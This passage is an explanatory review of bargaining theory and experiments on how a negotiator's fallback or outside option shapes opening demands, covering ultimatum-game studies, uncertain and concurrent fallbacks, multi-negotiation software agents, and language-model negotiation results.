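A better fallback therefore still raises the seller's ask. If her cost rises from 0.2 to 0.3, her ask goes from 0.383 to 0.45 and her chance of a sale drops from 55 to 45 per cent. The ask rises two thirds as fast as her cost, compared with half as fast in a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Because the price is the midpoint of the ask and the bid, it rises by only half of any increase in her ask, so she adds a smaller margin to her cost. With a cost of 0, she asks for 0.25, rather than the 0.5 she would ask for in a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

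The buyer shades his bid for the same reason, and trades are lost as a result. The bid reaches the ask only if

*v* ≥ *c* + 1/4,

so the parties miss every deal in which the buyer values the good more than the seller does but by less than a quarter. That is 44 per cent of all worthwhile trades. They are the least valuable ones, however, and account for only 16 per cent of the possible gains. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can secure all of the gains in this kind of situation without an outside subsidy.

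Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, give the solution for a seller whose cost *c* lies between 0 and 100 and a buyer whose value lies between 0 and 200. The seller asks 2*c*/3 + 50. If the buyer's value also stopped at 100, she would ask 2*c*/3 + 25. Her beliefs about the buyer change the constant, but each extra unit of cost still raises her ask by two thirds of a unit.

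People also shade their offers when it can't help them. In Parco and Murphy's experiment, a bonus for reaching a deal made each party's earnings depend only on the other party's offer, so a party's own offer affected only whether they traded. Offering one's true limit was then the best strategy whatever the other side did. The instructions explained this, but the forty students kept misstating their limits over fifty rounds. An ask well above a seller's cost is therefore weak evidence that she has calculated what her fallback is worth.

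### Opponents who may be stubborn

An opponent may also be unsure whether a bold demand is serious. In 2000, Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul analyzed bargaining in which a few people refuse to accept less than a fixed share. Suppose these people demand 0.7 of a pie that loses a tenth of its value each round, and everyone else demands the usual 0.526. Anyone who demands 0.7 must then be stubborn, so the other party should settle for 0.3. But that gives ordinary players a reason to demand 0.7 too. In equilibrium some of them do, and their opponents sometimes hold out, which delays agreement.

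Outside options can remove the reason to pretend to be stubborn. *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties* (Compte and Jehiel, 2002) shows that if both parties prefer leaving to accepting the stubborn demand, there is only one equilibrium, in which each party reveals as soon as possible that it is not stubborn. Suppose both have an outside option worth a third of the pie. A player who faces a demand for 0.7 and believes the opponent is stubborn will leave, because a third is more than the 0.3 on offer. An ordinary player who demands 0.7 therefore gets only a third, and does better by asking for 0.526.

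When players might be stubborn, improving both sides' fallbacks makes the first demand more moderate, because the opponent can now respond to a bold one by leaving. This reverses the usual effect of better fallbacks on the opening. If both players knew that neither was stubborn, an outside option worth one third of the surplus would make no difference, by the outside option principle. Compte and Jehiel reach a similar conclusion when only one party has an option.

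The size of the option matters, though. An option of 0.25 would not deter anyone from copying a demand for 0.7, since accepting the remaining 0.3 would still be better than leaving. Similarly, an option of one third would not deter anyone from copying a stubborn player who demands 0.6, since that leaves 0.4.

Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen tested this with the same numbers in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types* (2022). In two of their four main treatments, subjects knew that they had a 25 per cent chance of facing a computer that always insisted on 0.7. The share of subjects' first demands that were for 0.7 fell from 45 per cent without outside options to 13 per cent with an option of one third. In games between two people, the average delay fell from 1.6 rounds to 0.3.

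Without the computer players, the option made no difference to bold demands: about 11 per cent of first demands were above two thirds without the option and 10 per cent with it. Heggedal and colleagues suggest that people copy stubborn demands only when they share a belief about what a stubborn demand looks like. They did not measure beliefs, but restricting everyone to demands of 0.5 or 0.7 encouraged imitation much less than adding the computer players did. A negotiator who doesn't know whether the other side has a particular stubborn demand in mind can't count on this effect.

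The options also shortened the talks but did not save more of the pie overall, because some subjects left even when the offer was worth more than a third. Leaving gave each party a third and wasted the rest. Heggedal and colleagues attribute these exits to a dislike of unequal shares, because exits became rarer as the offers approached an even split. A proposer who assumes the other side will accept anything better than its outside option therefore underestimates the risk of a bold opening.

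## What people do in experiments

The ultimatum game is the simplest laboratory version of a single offer. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or refuses. If both players cared only about money, the proposer's fallback would have no effect on the offer. But responders often refuse small shares, and proposers don't know the smallest share a given responder will accept. The proposer therefore faces much the same choice as Bo or Aruna.

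### Ultimatum games with a fallback

Kohnz (2005), in *Bargaining Impasse*, reports an experiment that she ran with Heike Hennig-Schmidt at the University of Bonn. Forty proposers and 40 responders bargained in pairs over 22 tokens worth €0.60 each. Each pair played eleven versions of the game, which differed only in what the two players would receive after a refusal. Both players knew these amounts. Without seeing the proposer's choice, responders stated the smallest offer they would accept, and nobody learned any results until the end. Kohnz calls the payments after a refusal "outside options", but the players received them automatically, so they are reservation values.

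In half of the pairs, the proposer usually had the better fallback. The table covers the versions in which the responders in those pairs had no fallback. The refusal rates come from comparing every offer with the minimum each responder would accept.

| Proposer's fallback | Half the pie plus half the fallback | Average demand | Most that responders would let the proposer keep, on average | Refusals |
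|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 11.9 | 11.5 | 23% |
| 2 | 12 | 13.9 | 11.6 | 51% |
| 4 | 13 | 15.2 | 13.7 | 54% |
| 6 | 14 | 14.7 | 12.6 | 64% |
| 8 | 15 | 15.5 | 13.5 | 62% |
| 10 | 16 | 15.7 | 14.3 | 61% |
| 12 | 17 | 17.8 | 15.6 | 68% |
| 16 | 19 | 18.4 | 16.9 | 57% |

Proposers with better fallbacks generally asked for more, and responders refused them more often, as the theory of a single offer predicts. Both changes are statistically significant for every fallback of 8 tokens or more. The average demand was always within 2.2 tokens of half the pie plus half the fallback, which is the benchmark from both the single-offer model and Nash's solution.

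But the theory of a single offer assumes that the proposer's fallback does not affect the probability that a given offer is accepted, and here it did. Responders knew about the fallback and let proposers with better ones keep more. Refusals still rose, because these proposers increased their demands by more than responders would accept.

Refusals rose most, from 23 to 51 per cent, when proposers went from having no fallback to having the smallest one, 2 tokens. Without a fallback, 18 of the 20 proposers offered an equal split, and with 2 tokens, 7 did. The pattern was similar in the versions where the responder had a fallback of 6. When the proposer's fallback rose from 6 to 8, the average demand rose only from 12.3 to 12.8 tokens, but equal splits fell from 60 to 15 per cent of offers and refusals rose from 37 to 52 per cent.

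Kohnz also summarises a 2004 experiment by Buchan, Croson and Johnson in which some proposers had a fallback worth a fifth of the pie and others had none. The fallback lowered the average offer from about 45 to 40 per cent of the pie in the United States and from 51 to 46 per cent in Japan. American responders lowered the average minimum they would accept from 38 to 33 per cent, while Japanese responders raised theirs from 39 to 44 per cent. Responders who know about a proposer's fallback can therefore either accept less or demand more.

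### What the bolder demands earned

Kohnz's figures allow a rough estimate of what proposers would have earned if each had met every responder. They would have averaged about 8.5 tokens with no fallback, but at most 7.9 with a fallback of 2, including the fallback itself. The fallback lowered these proposers' earnings because so many of them stopped offering half.

Equal splits were hard to improve on. When nobody had a fallback, 17 of the 20 responders would have accepted half of the pie, and no more than 6 would have accepted less. If those answers had stayed the same, a proposer with a fallback of 2 tokens would have averaged 9.65 tokens by offering half. According to the formula for the switching point, the proposer could have gained by asking for more than half only if the fallback was worth at least 7.7 tokens, or about 35 per cent of the pie.

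Larger fallbacks probably justified asking for more than half, but not for as much as proposers asked. If offers and minimum acceptable offers both followed bell curves with the averages and spreads that Kohnz reports, proposers with a fallback of 8 tokens would have gained about 1.4 tokens over it on average. They could have gained about 3 by always offering 9 tokens and keeping 13, but they demanded 15.5 on average. The estimate is crude because people favour equal splits and round numbers, but it implies a refusal rate of 60 per cent, close to the actual 62.

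Proposers with a better fallback were right to demand more, but they raised their demands too much. A proposer with a good fallback who is refused more often may therefore be asking for too much.

### Disagreement about what is fair

Kohnz finds that refusals become more common when only the responder's fallback improves, which should not happen if refusals resulted only from a calculated gamble. In the other half of her experiment, responders usually had the better fallback. When the proposer had no fallback and the responder's rose from 0 to 16 tokens, the average offer rose from 8.1 to 15.8 tokens. But the average minimum that responders would accept rose from 9.9 to 16.0, so many offers still fell short. Refusal rates ranged from 25 to 46 per cent and were lowest when the responder's fallback was 10 tokens, just under half of the pie.

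The version without any fallbacks is a less reliable baseline in this half of the experiment, because playing other versions first affected how people played it. Proposers offered an average of 8.1 tokens, compared with 10.1 in the other half under the same rules. Those who played this version late offered about 3 tokens less than those who played it early. Kohnz suggests that the late players wanted to take advantage of a rare chance to face a responder without a better fallback. She therefore allows for the order of play before concluding that refusals rose.

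Knez and Camerer found even more frequent refusals in a 1995 experiment that Kohnz describes. Proposers had a fallback of 30 per cent of a $10 pie, and responders had either 20 or 40 per cent.

| Responder's fallback | Average offer | Responders' average minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the pie | 38% | 42.7% |
| 40% of the pie | 42.5% | 49.6% |

Responders rejected between 45 and 48 per cent of offers, although any agreement would have been worth at least $3 more than the two players' outside options combined. Knez and Camerer suggested that players might "self-servingly disagree about what constitutes a fair offer".

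When players have unequal fallbacks, there is more than one reasonable idea of a fair split. Suppose two players are dividing 22 tokens and only the proposer has a fallback, worth 8. An equal split of the total gives each player 11. An equal split of the surplus, the 14 tokens left after subtracting the fallback, gives the proposer 15 and the responder 7. In Kohnz's experiment, the average offer in this case was 6.6 tokens, close to the 7 given by the rule that favours the proposer, while responders wanted at least 8.5 on average. When the fallbacks are equal, both rules give the same split, so players have less to argue about.

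*Self-Serving Use of Equity Rules in Bargaining with Asymmetric Outside Options* (Hennig-Schmidt, Irlenbusch and colleagues, 2013) derives three fairness rules that together explain 43 per cent of the offers in its ultimatum games. Proposers used different rules in different situations and tended to choose the one that paid them most. Responders behaved similarly, which led to frequent refusals.

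In Kohnz's theoretical model, when players know each other's preferences, bargaining breaks down only if the proposer has a biased idea of fairness and doesn't realize it. Such a proposer expects the responder to share their view of what is fair and so underestimates the least the responder will accept. Kohnz didn't measure what the players considered fair, so her experiment can't show that this happened. But it would explain why even a small fallback led to so many refusals. The fallback raised what proposers asked for by 2 tokens on average but hardly changed what responders would accept.

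The practical difficulty for a negotiator with a good fallback is estimating how likely the other side is to accept an offer. The fallback may seem to justify a larger share, and the negotiator can easily assume that the other side agrees.

### How closely the terms follow the fallback

In an ultimatum game, only one side makes a proposal. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, gave both sides the same powers. At the University of Aberdeen, 176 participants bargained in pairs over £10. Half of them played Nash's demand game, in which each player makes a single demand. The others had two minutes to exchange as many proposals as they liked. Participants earned their fallbacks by converting strings of letters into numbers, at 15p per string.

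Nash's solution predicts that when a player's fallback rises by £1, that player gains 50p and the opponent loses 50p. Anbarci and Feltovich measure how much a player's payoff changes with their own fallback and with the opponent's, add the sizes of the two effects, and compare the sum with the predicted £1. The table gives the sum as a percentage of the prediction.

| Rules | Neither fallback above half the pie | One fallback above half the pie |
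|---|---|---|
| One demand each | 27% | 70% |
| Two minutes of proposals | 67% | 82% |

Participants responded to the fallbacks under every set of conditions, but usually much less than Nash's solution predicts. The estimate is statistically compatible with the full predicted response only with free proposals and one fallback above half the pie.

Equal splits are the main reason for the difference between the columns. When neither player's fallback was worth more than half the pie, equal splits made up 54 per cent of agreements in the demand game and 42 per cent in the game with free proposals. When one player's fallback was worth more than half, these shares fell to 5 and 8 per cent. An equal split would have cost that player money, so pairs who agreed usually chose a different division.

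The rules matter because a player in the demand game can't correct a mistake. Asking for half is the obvious way to avoid asking for too much, but only 62 per cent of pairs in that game reached an agreement, compared with 80 per cent with free proposals. A player who expects most opponents to ask for half may do best to ask for half too, even with a better fallback than theirs. Players who respond only weakly to their fallback can therefore be reacting sensibly to other people's habits.

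Anbarci and Feltovich's review of earlier work shows that such weak responses are common:

- In their own 2013 experiment, the computer drew fallbacks of between 5 and 45 per cent of the pie at random. The combined response was about 40 per cent of the prediction in the demand game and 60 per cent with free proposals.
- In a 1993 experiment with alternating offers by Kahn and Murnighan, changes in bargaining power had between 48 and 88 per cent of their predicted effect, depending on the measure.
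- In a 2007 experiment by Fischer, Güth and Pull, players named both an ambitious demand and a more modest one to use if the ambitious demands clashed. Both responded to the fallbacks about three quarters as much as predicted.
- In Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues' ultimatum games, offers moved 45 per cent as much as predicted and responders' minimums 55 per cent.

Kohnz's proposers responded more to fallbacks than most. Their average demand rose by 0.41 tokens for each extra token of fallback between 0 and 16, compared with the predicted 0.5. They saw eleven pairs of fallbacks one after another, which may have drawn their attention to the differences.

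Anonymity may matter as well. In a 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer, people who bargained face to face and signed a joint record of any agreement often chose an equal split, even when one of them could have got about 80 per cent of the pie by refusing. People also rely a little more on a fallback they have earned. Anbarci and Feltovich mention a later experiment by Feltovich in which earned fallbacks had a slightly but significantly larger effect than randomly assigned ones.

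### Tests of the outside option principle

Experiments on alternating offers have reached "apparently disparate conclusions", according to Zwick and Mak in *Gaming with Fairness*. The outside option principle has predicted their results comparatively well, starting with *An Outside Option Experiment* in 1989. Brekke and colleagues later tested the principle with more extreme outside options.

One experiment in Oslo had 264 participants, of whom 136 played games with valuable outside options. Each pair divided a pie of 80 units, and each player had an option worth 20 or 60 units. The pie and the options lost a tenth of their value after every round. Some participants received their options at random, while others competed for the larger ones in a letter-coding task. Only the player answering an offer could leave, and the other player then received nothing.

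The table gives the average share received by the player who answered the first offer, including games that ended when a player left.

| Responder's option | Proposer's option | Predicted share for the responder | Actual share, random options | Actual share, earned options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 47% | 48% | 47% |
| 60 | 20 | 75% | 70% | 70% |
| 60 | 60 | 75% | 75% | 71% |
| 20 | 60 | 25% | 52% | 42% |

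Responders with an option of 60 received between 70 and 75 per cent of the pie, close to the prediction. But these averages include games in which the responder left, and the agreements alone fit the theory less well. A responder who leaves with 60 out of 80 units gets exactly 75 per cent, and about half of the games ended that way when only the responder had the large option. When these games ended in agreement, responders got an average of 66 per cent with random options and 63 per cent with earned ones, less than they could have had by leaving.

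The prediction fails badly when only the proposer has an option of 60. In that case, the responder is predicted to receive 25 per cent. If the responder refused the first offer and made a counteroffer, the proposer could leave with three quarters of the remaining pie, so the responder could keep only a quarter of it, or 22.5 per cent of the original. Leaving at once with 20 units is worth more, 25 per cent, so the proposer has to offer that much. Responders actually received 52 per cent with random options and 42 per cent with earned ones, a difference that is not statistically significant.

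In games that ended in agreement, proposers with the large option kept 47 per cent of the pie when options were random and 51 per cent when they were earned. That is about 40 units in a first-round deal. If the responder had made a counteroffer instead, the proposer could have left in the second round with 54 units.

This case bears most directly on opening offers because the person making the first offer has the good fallback. The rules may explain some of the caution, since a proposer could use the option only after a counteroffer and got nothing if the responder left immediately. The predicted offer of 20 units gives the responder no more than leaving does, so even slight annoyance would be a reason to leave. When options were earned, responders in these games left 30 per cent of the time. A proposer has less reason to open boldly with an option that is available only after a counteroffer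 than with a fallback that is available after any refusal.

Although in theory nobody should leave any of these games, responders or their opponents left 26 per cent of games with random options and 41 per cent of those with earned ones. Most of these exits followed a first offer below the responder's option. Such an offer led to an exit in 80 per cent of games with random options and 65 per cent of those with earned ones. When the first offer was at least as good as the option, someone still left in 9 per cent of games with random options and 24 per cent of those with earned ones.

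Brekke and colleagues suggest that proposers hoped responders with large options would accept a more equal division. People may also feel more entitled to an option they have earned, and so be more willing to use it. The other 128 participants had outside options worth zero, but some still left. Exits ended 6 per cent of their games when the experimenters assigned each player's contribution to the pie at random, and 9 per cent when players had earned their contributions.

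The experiment can't show whether an option works as an outside option or as a threat point, because the two predictions are nearly the same for the values it uses. Options of 20 and 60 add up to the whole pie, so Nash's formula gives the same division of 25 and 75 per cent. With two options of 20, both approaches predict an equal or almost equal split. The case for the principle over Nash's formula therefore depends more on the 1989 experiment, which compared the two predictions directly.

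### A weak fallback as an anchor

In all these experiments, the players knew how much there was to divide. In many real negotiations, negotiators have to guess, and the value of their fallback can influence the guess. This is an example of what psychologists call anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have in mind.

Michael Schaerer, Roderick Swaab and Adam Galinsky reported in 2015 that negotiators with a weak alternative made lower first offers and got worse deals than negotiators with no alternative at all. Those without an alternative felt less powerful, but they had no low figure to lower their first offer. The effect disappeared when negotiators with a weak alternative focused on a higher number instead.

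This contradicts the prediction that a better fallback never favours a safer offer, since even a poor alternative is worth more than none. But a fallback of 2 tokens made Kohnz's proposers ask for more. They knew there were 22 tokens to divide, which was a much better starting point than the fallback for deciding what to ask for. A seller with one low bid and little idea of what the next buyer would pay is more prone to anchoring. She can use the bid to work out what she would lose by being refused, but she may also treat it as evidence of what the house is worth.

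## Fallbacks that are uncertain or come from other negotiations

A second buyer's bid is rarely as firm as Aruna's. The buyer may set a time limit, lose interest or fail to get a mortgage. A seller with no bid may be talking to other people who could still make one. Before choosing an offer, an agent in this position has to work out what it would get on average if the offer were refused.

### A fallback that may not be there

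Suppose the fallback is worth *R* and is available with probability *q*, and the agent otherwise gets nothing. If *q* has nothing to do with this negotiation, a refusal is worth

*r* = *q* · *R*

on average, and every formula for a sure fallback holds with this value.

Bo should switch from fast food to sushi when *r* passes 0.09/0.7, or about 0.129. Suppose the freezer meal is worth 0.2 but somebody may have eaten it, and *q* is the chance that it is still there. Sushi is then the better proposal only if *q* · 0.2 is more than 0.129, so *q* must be above 9/14, or about 0.64. If *q* is 0.5, proposing fast food is worth 0.28 and proposing sushi is worth 0.26.

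Bo could also look in the freezer first. Half the time the meal is there, and Bo proposes sushi, worth 0.34. Otherwise Bo proposes fast food, worth 0.27. The average is 0.305, which is 0.025 more than Bo would get without looking. Looking would gain Bo nothing if Bo made the same proposal either way.

The product *q* · *R* is the exact value of the uncertain fallback when *R* is a utility. When *R* is an amount of money or a share of a pie, a risk-averse agent values the fallback at less than its average. Suppose an agent demands a share *x* of a pie, and the other side accepts with probability 1 − *x*. If a refusal leads to a coin toss between a share of 0.2 and nothing, a risk-neutral agent should ask for 0.55, the same as with a sure fallback of 0.1. An agent with square-root utility should ask for 0.43, compared with 0.48 if the 0.1 were certain.

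### A fallback that expires or disappears

If Aruna's bid expires tonight, she can't use it after another week of haggling with Mohan. After a first refusal, she must either take the bid or continue without it, so the refusal is worth as much to her as the better of those two options.

The table shows the effect on an agent that has time for two demands and learns nothing about the opponent from a refusal. Without a fallback, the second demand is worth 0.25.

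| Fallback | First demand if it lasts to the end | First demand if it expires after the first refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 0.2 | 0.680 | 0.625 |
| 0.4 | 0.745 | 0.700 |

An expiring fallback resembles an outside option, since it has no effect until it is worth more than continuing to negotiate. It can also give an agent a reason to leave early. Florijn and colleagues find no reason to leave early when offers are free, but in their model the fallback remains available until the deadline.

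A fallback may also disappear at random. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the freezer meal disappears before each of Ace's answers, and Bo can make two proposals. The meal survives both rounds with probability 0.64, so it is worth 0.128 at the start. The best fixed plan is to propose sushi and then fast food, which is worth 0.406. Bo can raise this to 0.413 by checking the freezer after Ace refuses sushi. If the meal is still there, it has an 80 per cent chance of lasting another round and is worth 0.16, so the Italian is the better second proposal. If the meal has gone, Bo should propose fast food.

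Fallbacks can also improve during the talks. *Outside Option and Optimal Bargaining Dynamics* (2022) gives the example of a worker whose outside option rises when a rival firm makes an offer and falls when none arrives. The firm negotiating with the worker has to choose a wage and how long to give the worker to look elsewhere. *Dynamic Outside Options and Optimal Negotiation Strategies* works out the best strategy for a party in the firm's position that can commit in advance. When the other side is tempted to leave, this party should gradually offer a larger share and more time.

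### When the fallback fails along with the deal

An agent can lose both the deal and the fallback because of the same event. If house prices fall, Mohan may refuse Aruna's price and the second buyer may withdraw.

Suppose Bo's fallback, still worth 0.2, is dinner with another friend who works in Ace's office. On busy days, Ace has no time for sushi and the friend often works late. The friend is free every evening when Ace would accept sushi, but on only 60 per cent of the others. Overall, the friend is free on 68 per cent of evenings, above the threshold of 64 per cent. But Bo should propose fast food, because it is worth 0.282, compared with 0.276 for sushi.

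The overall chance that the friend is free is misleading because it includes evenings when Ace would accept sushi and Bo wouldn't need the friend. If Ace would accept fast food whenever sushi is acceptable, the choice between them matters only on evenings when Ace would accept fast food but refuse sushi. The 64 per cent threshold applies to the chance that the friend is free on those evenings, which is 60 per cent here.

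For the same reason, a link between the deal and the fallback can justify a bolder offer. Suppose the market is equally likely to be strong or weak. In a strong market, the agent has a fallback of 0.4, and the opponent's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. In a weak market, the agent has no fallback, and the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. If the fallback had the same average value but no link to the market, the agent should ask for 0.6 and expect 0.36. With the link, it should ask for 0.7, although it can expect only 0.29. Any demand above 0.5 fails in a weak market, so raising it further increases the risk of refusal only in a strong market, where the agent is sure to have the fallback.

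The opponent's behaviour can also change when the values of the fallback and the deal depend on the same fact, which only one side knows. *A Theory of Bargaining Deadlock* (Hwang, 2013) studies a seller who knows the quality of a product and a buyer who doesn't. At random times, the seller receives an outside option whose value depends on that quality. If the option is important enough, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer never learns the quality and keeps making the same randomised offer, so the talks look deadlocked.

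### Two sellers at once

Many fallbacks are other ongoing negotiations. Suppose a buyer wants one second-hand piano, which is worth £1,000 to her, and has found two sellers. She thinks each seller's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from £0 to £1,000, and that the two limits are unrelated. She can make one offer to each seller at the same time, and if both accept, she can choose which deal to confirm.

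With only one seller, she should offer £500 and expect to gain £250. With two, she should offer one seller, A, less than the other, B. If A accepts, she buys from A, so her offer to B matters only if A refuses. She then has no other fallback, so her best offer to B is again £500. The £250 she expects to gain from B is her fallback in the talks with A, so she should offer A £375. Her total expected gain is £391.

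She will offer too little if she treats each seller as a sure fallback for the other. Suppose she uses a separate program for each seller, and each program uses the other's expected gain as its fallback. Both start with a fallback of £250, which gives an offer of £375 and an expected gain of £391, including the fallback. When they exchange this new figure, both offers fall to about £305. Each exchange counts the same two sellers again as if they were new, which is like adding rounds to the negotiation, so the forecasts rise towards £1,000 while the offers fall towards zero. Her true expected gain is £381 with offers of £375 and £359 with offers of £305, and it eventually falls to nothing. She therefore has to choose the two offers together to maximise her total expected gain.

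The best pair of offers also depends on the rules and on how similar the sellers are. If the first acceptance binds the buyer and either seller may answer first, she should offer both about £423 and expect to gain £385. If the two sellers always have the same limit, the problem is the same as making two demands of one opponent with a fixed limit, and she should offer £333 and £667 for an expected gain of £333.

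### Software that coordinates several negotiations

*Dynamic Outside Options in Alternating-Offers Negotiations* (Li, Giampapa and Sycara, 2005) models outside options as affecting a negotiating agent's strategy by changing its reservation price. The model starts with a single negotiation, then adds simultaneous negotiations, and finally includes opportunities that may arrive later. In experiments, an agent's utility improved significantly when it took outside options into account. Its utility was higher on average when it considered both the options it already had and those that might still arrive.

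Williams, Robu and colleagues (2012), in *Negotiating Concurrently with Unknown Opponents in Complex, Real-Time Domains*, designed an agent with a separate thread for each opponent and a coordinator that sets the targets. Each thread predicts how its opponent will concede, based on the offers it has received. The coordinator uses these predictions to choose a time to aim for and a target utility. In the simpler of two versions, all threads share one target *u*, and the agent maximises

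*u* · [1 − (1 − *P*₁) · (1 − *P*₂) · … · (1 − *P*ₙ)],

where *P*ᵢ is the chance that opponent *i* would agree to a deal worth *u*. The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one opponent agrees. For the two piano sellers, this formula gives the two offers of £423.

The other version allows a different target for each thread. Both versions set targets as if the first agreement ends the other talks, in which case the piano buyer can't gain by making different offers in different threads. Williams and colleagues found no significant difference between the versions in their tests either, partly because the more flexible one needs more computing time and so makes fewer offers.

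Once the agent has a deal, that deal becomes its fallback while it looks for a better one. Cancelling the first deal carries a penalty of 0.1. Under what Williams and colleagues call a rule of thumb, the agent accepts a new deal only if it is worth at least 10 per cent more than the sum of the old deal's value and the penalty. An agent with a deal worth 0.6 therefore needs a new one worth at least 0.77.

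The agent was tested against two to seven finalists from the 2011 negotiating competition, any of which might leave early, as if it had made a deal elsewhere. Depending on the number of opponents, the agent's average utility was 13 to 26 per cent higher than that of an earlier strategy by Nguyen and Jennings. Imposing a prohibitive penalty for cancelling a deal reduced utility by no more than 0.04, so most of the benefit came from the other talks rather than from the right to cancel.

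*A Survey on One-To-Many Negotiation* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2025) compares 22 papers on agents that negotiate with several opponents. In nearly half of the papers, the agent wants only one deal. About 40 per cent allow agents to cancel deals, and a third require a separate confirmation before a deal becomes binding.

When an agent wants several deals, a single negotiation thread may have no fallback value of its own. In the survey's example, a buyer needs equal amounts of strawberries, bananas and pears for a smoothie, so how much she loses if the strawberry deal fails depends on how much of the other fruit she has bought. The survey calls such utility functions "global" because they assign a value only to the complete set of deals. With a global utility function, an agent can't simply give each thread a reservation value and run an ordinary two-party strategy.

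*Multi-deal Negotiation* (Baarslag, 2024) proposes that each negotiation thread send the coordinator its estimated acceptance probabilities and expected outcome. *Negotiation Strategies for Combining Partials Deals in One-To-Many Negotiations* (Florijn, 2024) describes work in progress that would represent the other threads as a fallback available with some probability. The piano example suggests that this probability can't be a fixed input, because it changes with the offers the other threads make.

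### A tournament of software negotiators

*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, November 2026) compared nine kinds of agent in a simulated freight market. Every carrier negotiated with every shipper at the same time, and each side had six turns. A matching algorithm then paired carriers with shippers, so a carrier could agree a price and still lose the job to a cheaper rival. A carrier's score was the price minus the route's reference price, or zero if it got no job.

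The table gives the carriers' results in a balanced market and in one where carriers outnumbered shippers by nine to seven.

| Carrier's strategy | Jobs won, balanced | Average score, balanced | Jobs won, few shippers | Average score, few shippers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning with a learned acceptance rule | 79% | $98.5 | 62% | $65.1 |
| Reinforcement learning in isolated talks | 62% | $90.4 | 16% | $40.8 |
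| Optimisation with a fitted trend | 80% | $83.5 | 69% | $64.4 |
| Optimisation | 79% | $79.8 | 76% | $75.4 |
| Search | 69% | $71.4 | 23% | $30.6 |
| Imitation learning | 89% | $46.4 | 86% | $59.9 |
| Reinforcement learning against rivals | 92% | $28.7 | 92% | $36.4 |
| Fixed rules with a continuation value | 92% | −$21.8 | 89% | −$40.4 |
| Fixed rules | 93% | −$45.8 | 94% | −$62.1 |

In the balanced market, the top four do not differ significantly. The optimising agents choose their offers with the formula for a single offer, using a continuation value in place of *r*. Measured on a scale from the worst price the agent may accept (0) to its target (1), this continuation value is

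½ · (other side's offer + own last offer) · √(share of turns left) · [(1 − *w*) + *w* · *p*].

Here *p* is the share of the agent's other negotiations that have closed or look ready to close, and *w* is the weight given to them. Suppose *w* is 0.5, half the turns are left, the other side offers 0.4 and the agent last asked for 0.8. If *p* is 1, continuing is worth 0.42, so the agent should refuse the offer. If *p* is 0, continuing is worth only 0.21, so it should accept.

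This is a heuristic rather than an estimate of what the agent would receive. It treats good prospects elsewhere as a multiplier on the value of the present talks, so the continuation value falls to zero at the deadline even if the agent has an excellent deal available in another negotiation.

The formula also leaves out the score for getting no job. Carriers could accept prices from 7.5 per cent below the reference price to 7.5 per cent above it. Getting no job scored the same as getting a job at the reference price, so a carrier's true reservation value was the reference price, or 0.5 on the agents' scale. But the rule-based carriers would take any permitted price on their last turn. In the balanced market they won more than 90 per cent of the jobs and lost money on average. They could have avoided any loss by refusing every price below the reference price.

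One of the learning agents effectively had no information about its other talks, because the input meant for them stayed at a neutral value in training and in the tournament. As a shipper, it opened one negotiation at about 94 per cent of the highest price it could pay, and it earned significantly less than each of its eight rivals in the balanced market. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues blame the missing information but have not yet tested a corrected version.

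They also entered nine language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, all much weaker than today's best. The models did significantly worse than the two strongest other agents in 32 of 36 comparisons and never significantly better. The prompts gave each model its price limits and the history of the current talks but nothing about its other negotiations, so the models could not use those as a fallback. Two models beat the rule-based carrier even though they won only 38 per cent and 3 per cent of the jobs, mostly because getting no job scored better than that carrier's bad deals.

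### What language models do with a fallback

Other experiments show that language models don't always reject deals worse than their fallback. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations between five frontier models. Models accepted deals that left them worse off than no deal, and failed to walk away when there was nothing to gain. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept loss-making offers despite having been given its own value or cost.

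Models did better when the payoff for failing to agree was explicit and they only had to vote. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), a model played the representatives of three groups, one of whom proposed a plan that needed all three votes. If anyone voted no, each group received its fallback. The representatives approved all 37 offers that benefited everyone. On all 83 offers under which a group would have lost points, that group's representative voted no.

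The proposer did much worse. It saw everyone's payoffs, and two of the four possible plans benefited all three groups, but it proposed one of those in only 6 of 60 games. Showing it how many groups would gain from each plan raised this to 31, about the same as choosing at random. The proposer had difficulty taking account of the other parties' fallbacks when making an offer.

There is less evidence on opening offers. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models negotiated over a price, with agreement possible between $225,000 and $235,000. When they could exchange only numbers, every model opened at $225,000 as the buyer, while people started closer to the middle. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that opening offers influenced final agreements between models more than what the parties valued did. So if a model opens at the same point whatever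 its fallback, a better fallback may do little to improve its final terms.

None of these studies changes only the fallback and measures how the first offer responds. A direct test would give a model the same acceptance probabilities each time and vary only the payoff after a refusal. This would show whether the model changes its first offer, and whether it does so too much or too little.

### The cost of overrating a fallback

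An agent that treats an uncertain fallback as certain will ask for too much. Suppose the fallback is worth 0.5 but has only a 40 per cent chance of being available. Its true value is 0.2, so the agent should ask for 0.6 and expect 0.36. If it forgets the uncertainty, it asks for 0.75 and expects

0.25 · 0.75 + 0.75 · 0.2 = 0.3375.

The mistake reduces the agent's expected gain over its fallback by 0.0225, or about 14 per cent, and lowers the chance of a deal from 40 to 25 per cent. In general, the loss is a quarter of the square of the error in *r*.

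| What the agent thinks its fallback is worth | Demand | Chance of acceptance | Expected utility if the true value is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 45% | 0.3575 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 40% | 0.3600 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 35% | 0.3575 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.3375 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 10% | 0.2700 |

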